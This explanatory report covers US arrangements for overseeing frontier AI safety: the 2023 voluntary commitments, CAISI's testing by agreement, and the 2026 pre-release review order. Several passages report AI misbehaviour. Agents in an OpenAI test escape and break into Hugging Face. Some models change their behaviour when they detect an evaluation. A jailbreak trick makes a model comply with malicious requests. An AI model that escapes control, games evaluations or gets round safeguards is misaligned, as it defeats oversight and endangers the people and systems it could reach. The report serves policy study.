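# Public-private oversight of AI safety in the United States: the proposals, their precedents, and why federal efforts stalled

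## What public-private oversight of AI means

In public-private oversight of AI safety, government and private bodies divide the work of setting safety standards for the most capable AI systems, testing those systems, auditing the companies that build them, and enforcing the rules. US versions since 2023 include a federal testing center that works by agreement with companies, an executive order on reviewing models before release, a draft order for an industry-funded standards body, an accord that six companies signed at the White House, proposals for government-licensed private certifiers, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives. Most of the federal oversight now in operation is voluntary. Congress has not passed a safety law for these systems, though a few states have.

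### Frontier models and the harms at stake

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a company that makes one, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a frontier developer. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do many kinds of tasks, such as drafting a contract, repairing software and answering a question about viruses, so nobody can identify its dangers from a product description.

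Because the most advanced AI models keep changing, rules for "frontier" models need a way to define which models they cover. American policies and proposals have used at least three. The voluntary commitments of July 2023, reprinted in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. State bills mostly use the number of calculations needed to train a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, describes these thresholds, which often come with another for cost or revenue. The executive order of June 2026 relies on a classified test of what a model can do in cyber operations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. A count of calculations is easy to check, but it misses a model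 that reaches the same ability with less training. A capability test would catch that model if someone ran it in time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts AI harms into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic effects such as lost jobs. American oversight proposals focus on extreme cases of the first two. According to CSIS, every US bill it compared covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most add loss of human control. The bills also set a high threshold for catastrophe, typically more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and leave harms such as hiring discrimination to other laws.

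Cyberattack is the harm with the most evidence. All large software contains flaws, some of which let intruders in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reported that new AI capabilities had raised the number of such flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of such flaws on its own across the major operating systems. A list of these flaws helps both the people who patch software and those who attack it, so it matters a lot who gets it first.

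With biological weapons, the worry is that a model could help a novice do work that now takes years of training. The evidence for this risk is less direct. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, cite a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories on which OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of experts, though answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it. According to the press summary of the International AI Safety Report (2026), several companies put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Those tests don't show that the models provide such help, but failing to rule it out is worrying when the potential harm is on the scale of a pandemic.

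Another of these harms, loss of control, was until recently discussed mostly in thought experiments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines it as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. Between May and July 2026, during a test that OpenAI had set up, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models. Agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own, while chatbots wait for the next question, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The panel, 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, saw three conditions occur together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did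 not predict anything more severe, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

### Why governments consider sharing the work

Companies hold most of what an overseer would need. They employ the people who understand the models, own the computers, and can examine a new model before anyone outside knows it exists. According to Egan and colleagues, the United States has 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, and private owners hold almost 94 percent of that. Nuclear technology, by contrast, began in government laboratories such as Los Alamos.

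Government has legal force and classified knowledge that a company cannot get on its own. A developer can promise to hold back a dangerous model, but it cannot order its rivals to do the same, and sometimes it cannot tell whether the model is dangerous. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the American nuclear stockpile, to assess its models for nuclear risks. An Anthropic engineer might be unable to judge a model's answer about weapon design because the relevant facts are secret.

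Companies' incentives complicate this division of labor. In 2024 Google agreed to report publicly on what its systems can do. Egan and colleagues note that when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about a year later, it published a brief description of the model three weeks after launch and took more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. They expect competition, both among the companies and with China, to reduce disclosure further as safeguards become more expensive.

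None of this proves that private bodies should do any of the oversight. Government could close the gap by hiring, and Egan and colleagues also want more money for CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center began as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name again in autumn 2026, becoming CAISSI. The case for sharing oversight rests on a guess that an agency paying government salaries cannot recruit and equip enough people fast enough to keep up with the models, and that outside firms can.

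### Four functions

"Oversight" lumps together four jobs, and a restaurant kitchen is enough to separate them.

- Setting standards means writing down what counts as safe. A health code that requires chicken to reach 165 degrees Fahrenheit is a standard.
- Testing means examining the product. An inspector pushes a thermometer into the chicken.
- Auditing means examining the organization. The inspector reads the kitchen's temperature logs and asks whether the cooks fill them in honestly.
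- Enforcing means making the result count. The city closes the restaurant.

An AI standard might state how much help with a pathogen is too much for a model to give. Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous capabilities before the public can use it. An external audit is done by people outside the company and can cover its safety practices as well as its models.

The Hugging Face breach shows why testing and auditing, which people often conflate, should be distinguished. OpenAI was testing the agents when they escaped. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, a failure that an auditor could find by inspecting the laboratory. Tests are also less reliable now that some models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use and change their behavior accordingly. Enforcement may be the scarcest of the four. Bengio and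 colleagues judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

Public-private oversight can divide regulatory work among several bodies. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) proposed that government and industry write evaluation standards together, that a market of auditors check compliance, and that existing after-the-fact remedies remain as a backstop to both. Lawyers call it delegation when a government hands part of its regulatory work to a private body or to a company's own staff. Two kinds of private body recur in the American proposals. A self-regulatory organization makes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, under a government agency's supervision. A licensed certifier, which some bills call an independent verification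 organization, has government authority to check whether a developer meets a safety standard.

### Six questions

Two schemes can both promise "independent audits" and have almost nothing else in common. Six questions bring out the differences.

1. Who writes the standard? The companies know the most about their models and gain the most from an easy standard.
2. Who does the checking? It could be the developer's own staff, a private firm or a public agency. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe one draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would station government evaluators inside the companies, and two others that would rely on independent verification organizations.
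3. Who pays? A checker that lives on fees from the firm under examination has a reason not to lose the client.
4. Is joining compulsory? The answer can differ by level of government, since a state may require what Washington only requests. Hence the long fight over preemption, a federal law's power to displace state laws on the same subject.
5. What happens to a firm that refuses or fails? A compulsory scheme with a trivial fine may change less than a voluntary one that big customers insist on.
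6. Who oversees the overseer? Regulatory capture is the condition of a regulator that serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can happen to an agency as well as to a private body, so somebody has to be watching either one.

### The 2023 voluntary commitments

The first American attempt aimed at frontier models answered most of these questions in little detail. On July 21, 2023, President Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to announce a set of promises. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records them in fact-sheet form. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the announcement was notable simply because it singled out frontier models.

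The companies made eight pledges. They would test models internally and with outside experts, share information about risks with one another and with governments, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would also reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish each major model's abilities and limits. The last two pledges, to study societal risks and to build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, have little to do with oversight. The testing pledge was the most specific. It listed weapons, cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, and a model's ability to copy itself as areas to test.

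Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined on September 12. The July pledges applied to models more powerful than the industry's frontier, but the version these companies signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own previous best. Under the July wording, a company slightly behind the leaders could have kept releasing models without triggering the promises about particular models.

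The White House coordinated the drafting of the July text. Companies did the checking, along with outside experts they chose, and paid for it. Joining was optional. The text sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments and creates no body to detect violations. The companies meant the pledges to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes them as a bridge to government action.

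### One model under two arrangements

Suppose a developer, Tern Labs, is about to release a new model. In the last week of testing, its engineers discover that the model, if a user asks, can break into the software of a common hospital infusion pump about one time in five. A rival plans to launch in three weeks.

Under the 2023 commitments, Tern has done what it promised once it has tested the model and brought in outside experts. The experts are alarmed, but they cannot stop the launch, and there is no standard for whether one time in five is too often. Tern might delay, or it might add a filter that refuses requests about medical devices, ship on schedule, and leave the pump out of its public report. The commitments permit that omission where disclosure would be irresponsible. Tern also decides whether to tell the government about the pump.

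Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Under an imaginary licensing law with a similar outline, an agency writes a standard that bars models able to break into medical equipment unaided. The agency picks a licensed certifier and pays it from a levy on all developers. The certifier reproduces the result and fails Tern's model. Tern spends seven weeks repairing the model and loses its lead. If it releases the model without approval, the agency can go to court. A certifier that had approved the model would risk losing its license.

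The second arrangement protects the hospital, but it would not always be better. If the model had been harmless, Tern might have lost the same seven weeks waiting in a queue. If the standard had been written without anticipating the danger, the model would have passed and Tern would have received an official certificate for a dangerous product. The protection also depends on who pays the certifier. If Tern chose and hired its own, even if nothing else changed, a firm that failed the pump model might lose the next developer's business.

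### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

Where a line carries no source, its date comes from the White House pages above, from CSIS or from the Congressional Research Service.

- July 21, 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- September 12, 2023: Eight more companies join.
- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI.
- By the end of 2023: The Biden administration establishes the AI Safety Institute, according to the House Science Committee (2026).
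- May 2024: Leading developers sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's S.B. 1047.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renames the institute CAISI.
- July 2025: The White House releases its AI Action Plan.
- September 2025: Newsom signs S.B. 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
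- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
- December 2025: President Trump issues an order that creates a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- March 2026: The White House sends Congress recommendations that include preemption.
- April 2026: Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos.
- May 21, 2026: The expected signing date of an order on frontier models passes without a signature, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* recounts.
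- June 2, 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with a voluntary review before release.
- June 4, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan publish a draft of the Great American AI Act, by the account of Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.
- By July 2026: Illinois passes the first state requirement for annual outside audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).
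- July 23, 2026: The FRONTIER Act enters the House, Saxena reports.
- Early August 2026: The administration reportedly finalizes its voluntary framework and keeps it unpublished, according to the Center for American Progress.
- September 29, 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarizes.
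- October 4, 2026: President Trump announces an interagency Super Intelligence Force, per Crowell & Moring.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report.
- December 3, 2026: Officials and signers of the accord set a December 31 deadline for hiring external auditors, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.
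- By December 4, 2026: The MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act join a revised FRONTIER Act in Congress, Hashim and colleagues report.

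## Government testing by agreement with companies

Under the voluntary commitments of 2023, companies tested their own models or chose outside testers. Later that year, the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute, which gave the government its own testers. The institute has since changed its name twice and worked under two presidents who disagree about most AI policy. It is still the main federal body that examines frontier models before release, and it depends on companies agreeing to provide them.

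### Three names in three years

The institute grew out of President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that has worked on the science of measurement for more than a century and has no power to regulate AI companies. In February 2024 the department added a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofit groups to help write guidelines on topics such as red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weak points. Companies that joined the consortium did not have to hand over unreleased models.

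On August 29, 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Under each memorandum, the institute could get access to the company's major new models before and after their public release.

The institute continued after Biden's order ended, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as a shift in emphasis from safety toward standards and innovation. Trump's AI Action Plan also assigned the center to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results, and Lutnick made it the industry's main government contact for testing.

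In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI signed new agreements with the center. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan.

The third name uses Trump's term for AI, which he started calling "super intelligence" in September 2026, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

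### How a voluntary test works

A test starts from the memorandum, which sets the terms on which the center's staff get access to the company's models and do research with the company. Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memorandum has no legal force. A company could therefore stop sending models without breaking the law.

The developer then gives the staff access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about whether a model can write a working cyberattack if a filter blocks the request. Switching off system-level safeguards, the filters that the developer runs around the model, can leave model-level safeguards in place, which are the refusals built into the model by training. The comparisons in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used OpenAI and Anthropic models with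 the filters off but the trained refusals still active, so the scores could understate what those models can do once both layers are removed.

The staff tested those American models through cloud services. For Chinese models with public weights, they downloaded the weights and ran the models on the center's own servers. CAISI can therefore keep testing a Chinese open-weight model indefinitely, but the developer of a closed American model can cut off CAISI's access.

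Evaluators from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

The results go first to the company. In 2024 the institute planned to work with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic. The company decides what to do with the suggestions. NIST did not commit in either of its announcements to publishing a report on each model, and CAISI gave few details in its announcement about the 40-odd evaluations it had completed by May 2026.

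### Two published evaluations

CAISI has described its methods in most detail for its tests of Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) chose the overall set in advance, so it could not pick the benchmarks on which DeepSeek did badly.

| Benchmark | What the model must do | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
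|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve advanced high school math problems | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Work out abstract patterns | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek nearly keeps up in the first two rows and falls far behind in the other three. One possible explanation is that developers can train on public tests, and ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench are not public. This can't fully explain the results, because the hacking challenges come from a public platform and the gap there is just as wide, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. The science and math tests may also have become too easy to separate the best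 models.

To combine the results, CAISI borrows item response theory from educational testing, with the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures, giving each of the five domains equal weight. It then reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

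DeepSeek's model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. On CAISI's benchmarks, it looked about as good as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Such comparisons help a government judge how far ahead American companies are, but they are less useful for deciding whether a particular model is dangerous, since a model with an unremarkable average score could still be very good at hacking.

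In a separate test in July 2026, the center and the British institute examined the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best American models reached an average of 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-guarded company would be a harder target.

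The two institutes published this on July 23. Moonshot planned to release the weights by July 27, so anyone running vulnerable systems got a little warning. A memorandum with an American developer could not have delayed Moonshot's release.

These reports give less information about some harms. The biology test in the GLM-5.2 assessment records whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. The assessment has no test for loss of control. CAISI may test for accuracy and loss of control in private.

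### Ten million dollars and an empty chair

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, based on the figure in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year federal loan, which brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million for the year, and reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

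Most of the difficulty is hiring. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts the center needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the center to be able to recruit them for tours of duty, and agreed that it needed more money. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give the center a legal basis and $20 million a year, thought it needed closer to $100 million. The center does have some very good people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI.

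CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post account that officials acted when they realized where he had worked. The administration was feuding with Anthropic at the time. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quotes a department official as saying that everyone had understood Fall's appointment as temporary from the start. His exit is therefore weaker evidence of turmoil than Burns's. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and the center still had no permanent director in November.

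The British institute seems to matter more than CAISI, and money and vacancies don't fully explain why. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers. But the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The British institute also has closer ties to the rest of its government. Its chief technology officer, for example, advises the prime minister on AI.

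CAISI had no comparable standing in the summer of 2026, when the Trump administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. But according to Transformer, the outcome resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members, and CAISI's evaluations had little effect.

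### The order to stop publishing

The center's public work began to shrink in May 2026. The Commerce Department removed its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website within a week (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). People familiar with the matter later told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on frontier models (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, republished by Hindustan Times).

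In June, days after President Trump signed that order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. CAISI continued its internal testing. Some officials were angry at Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The halt was partial, at least at first. Reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out in July. They used American models for comparison, so they did not embarrass any American developer. In November, the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

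Nobody has given a detailed public reason. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a report on exactly how a model breaks into networks would help attackers. That would justify removing technical details or delaying the report until developers had fixed the problem. But it is a poor reason to withhold a summary, because CAISI had already shown with DeepSeek and Kimi that it could describe dangerous abilities without publishing instructions.

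Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. That month, five Democratic senators also wrote to the administration about its unexplained limits on access to American models. They called the process a "black box" and asked for an answer within 30 days, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. On October 6, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats were still seeking answers about the administration's testing framework.

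CAISI's publications had a political side even before the halt. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates." The measurements may well be right, but the department might not have published them so quickly if the American models had done worse.

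### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a story by The Information that CNA carried. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

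Critics see a threat to the center's independence. If its testers answer to political staff, the staff can soften findings to protect favored companies or make them harsher to hurt others. The way Burns lost his job makes this worry plausible. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also objects to treating model safety as mainly a national security issue, because that favors secrecy and pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

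Others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason to bring the center's leaders closer to White House decisions about AI. The Mythos episode supports this reading, because CAISI had the technical knowledge but people outside it were making the decision.

Both could turn out to be true, since a tester can have more influence and less freedom at the same time. The record so far supports the critics. If Lutnick did invite Kratsios and Cairncross in around April, the months of shared management include the deleted announcement and the order to stop publishing, and the center played only a minor part in the Mythos decision. The center does have a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, which might yet give its findings more weight. The White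 House had already removed a director and silenced the center before the move, and the move makes that control more direct.

### What an agreement can secure

A voluntary agreement can let the government test an unreleased model with its filters off. Companies have reason to cooperate when the testers are good, since they might find a flaw before a criminal does. Because public money pays for the work, CAISI does not have to worry about losing a developer's business.

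The agreements give the government almost no control over what happens after a model is tested. CAISI measures what models can do, but no federal standard sets how much hacking ability is too much, so no model can fail. Tern Labs, the imaginary developer from the previous section, could have signed an agreement, received the center's warning about the infusion pumps and still launched on schedule. A rival that had not signed one would not even have been warned. The administration did restrict Mythos and Fable, but it used export controls, a power CAISI does not hold.

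The agreements also do not protect the tester. It answers to the Commerce Department and, increasingly, the White House, while Congress has so far influenced it through a small budget and letters. A law could secure its existence and require it to publish, but the British example suggests a law would not be enough to make officials listen to it.

Frontier developers have nevertheless wanted a stronger center. In June 2026 OpenAI published a policy blueprint that called for giving CAISI more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised CAISI's sophisticated testing and its relationships with the leading developers. According to the Wall Street Journal, companies had also talked to the administration about the importance of preserving the center's power.

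Their interests partly explain this. By June the likely alternative was a larger role for security agencies, whose officials might slow a launch for reasons the company could not see or answer. CAISI was a familiar civilian office with staff who understood the models, and it could not block a release. Predictability also has commercial value. The five senators warned that customers who fear sudden cutoffs may switch to Chinese models. But David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, worried that overzealous testing could hold up American companies no matter which office did it.

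OpenAI had another motive to sign its agreement in August 2024. California's legislature was finishing S.B. 1047, a safety bill that OpenAI opposed, and having a competent federal tester would make it easier to argue that states should stay out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that testing should happen at the national level.

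## The 2026 executive order on reviewing models before release

After Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, some White House officials wanted a firmer arrangement than CAISI's agreements, with the security agencies involved. They drafted an executive order and came within hours of a signing ceremony in May. President Trump signed a milder version in June.

### What the May draft contained

The plan kept changing in the weeks before the draft leaked. At the start of May, officials were considering a review overseen by the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Cyber Director and the Director of National Intelligence, according to a New York Times report recounted in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, compared the plan on television to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a drug may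 go on sale. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down the comparison, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026).

The draft was much milder than drug approval. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it in full. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks, would have had 60 days to set up a review with these steps:

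1. The agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability and set a threshold.
2. A developer asks whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, and a model above the line becomes a "covered frontier model."
3. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 90 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

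In the draft, the 90 days ended when the trusted partners got the model, although most press accounts said they ended at the public release. The public could therefore wait more than 90 days after the government got the model. Suppose Tern Labs, the imaginary maker of the infusion-pump model, plans a public launch on November 1 and wants to give hospitals the model three weeks early. The hospitals would get it on October 11, and the government could have it 90 days earlier, from July 13.

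The draft also gave the Treasury the lead in forming a clearinghouse for software flaws. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they were real, and decide which patches should go out first. Thousands of organizations often run the same software, so a flaw that one bank finds is probably in other banks' systems too.

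Another section directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Görgen objects that users faced criminal penalties while developers were only invited to take part. But hacking was already illegal, so the section would have changed prosecutors' priorities without creating a new crime.

### The cancelled signing

Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday, May 21. The White House had invited the heads of the leading AI companies, and some executives were already on their way when he called off the ceremony. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the order, that it "could have been a blocker," and that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

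Most accounts trace the decision to David Sacks, who had left his job as Trump's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* relays reports that three White House officials, including Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, had briefed Sacks on the draft and that he had signaled he could accept it. Late on Wednesday he began to worry that the voluntary review would become compulsory in practice and that a future administration could abuse it. He then called Trump without warning the staff. He also reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating and that a federal review would slow them down and help China.

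The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called Trump and helped change his mind. Musk said this was false. He and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, said the conversations took place only after Trump had backed out, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. The evidence about Sacks is stronger, because Mint later reported that Wiles herself had told people that he persuaded Trump in a last-minute call. She and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were unhappy about it, and Bessent feared that AI-led attacks could severely disrupt the banking system.

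Another possible explanation is that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies, as Politico reported. That might explain a postponement, but it does not explain why Trump criticized the order's contents.

AI companies disagreed about the draft. Chris Lehane of OpenAI broadly supported it, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. Some of Trump's allies wanted him to go further. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged him to sign the order and called for more oversight of frontier models.

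### Could a voluntary review become compulsory?

The draft did not require developers to submit models. One clause stated that the section on frontier models did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. If Sacks meant that the draft created a licensing system, he was wrong.

But the clause offered little protection against what he worried would happen later. It only controlled how officials could interpret one section of the order. A later president could replace the order, just as Trump had rescinded Biden's, and Congress could pass a licensing law regardless. Developers could not have sued to enforce the clause, because the draft's general provisions ruled out any enforceable rights. Those provisions also preserved agencies' existing legal powers, so an agency that already had the power to restrict a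 model could still have used it.

A voluntary review can also become hard to refuse without any change in the law. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) warned that, under the version Trump later signed, companies with government contracts may find that they have to take part. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to permit every lawful use of its models. Other developers could see from this that a dispute with a government customer might be expensive.

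Trump's point about China has some merit. CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. A developer that held a model back for the full 90 days would lose about three months of that lead in reaching customers, although its engineers could work on the next model in the meantime. The delay is a good reason to shorten the review but a weak reason to have no review at all, especially since a developer in a hurry could have declined to take part.

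### The order of June 2

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is nearly identical to the draft and keeps the classified tests, the clearinghouse, the joint choice of trusted partners and the clause against licensing.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes from the draft. The final order cut the government's access from up to 90 days to up to 30, so Tern could hand over its model on September 11 instead of July 13. It also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the three lead agencies had to consult. The draft had listed only the director of NIST, who works under the Secretary.

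According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), the 30 days were a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. The compromise did not address Sacks's objection, since the wording on voluntary participation is the same in both versions. Either Trump cared more about the length of the delay than about Sacks's objection, or the order's supporters had persuaded him in the meantime.

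Mondaq also points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A bank with early access to a model like Mythos can repair its systems before its competitors do, so being chosen is worth money. The order charges developers no fee, and the agencies must pay for the work from funds Congress has given them.

### Which agency does the testing

Several parts of the government had a claim to run the review. Commerce had CAISI, which had experience testing unreleased models. The NSA had classified knowledge of how attackers operate. Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, coordinated cyber policy from the White House. Bessent's Treasury was worried about the banks. The Decoder notes that the Treasury's leading role surprised some people because CISA and NIST usually handle safety reviews. The Washington Post described an open dispute between the spy agencies and Commerce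 over who would control the testing.

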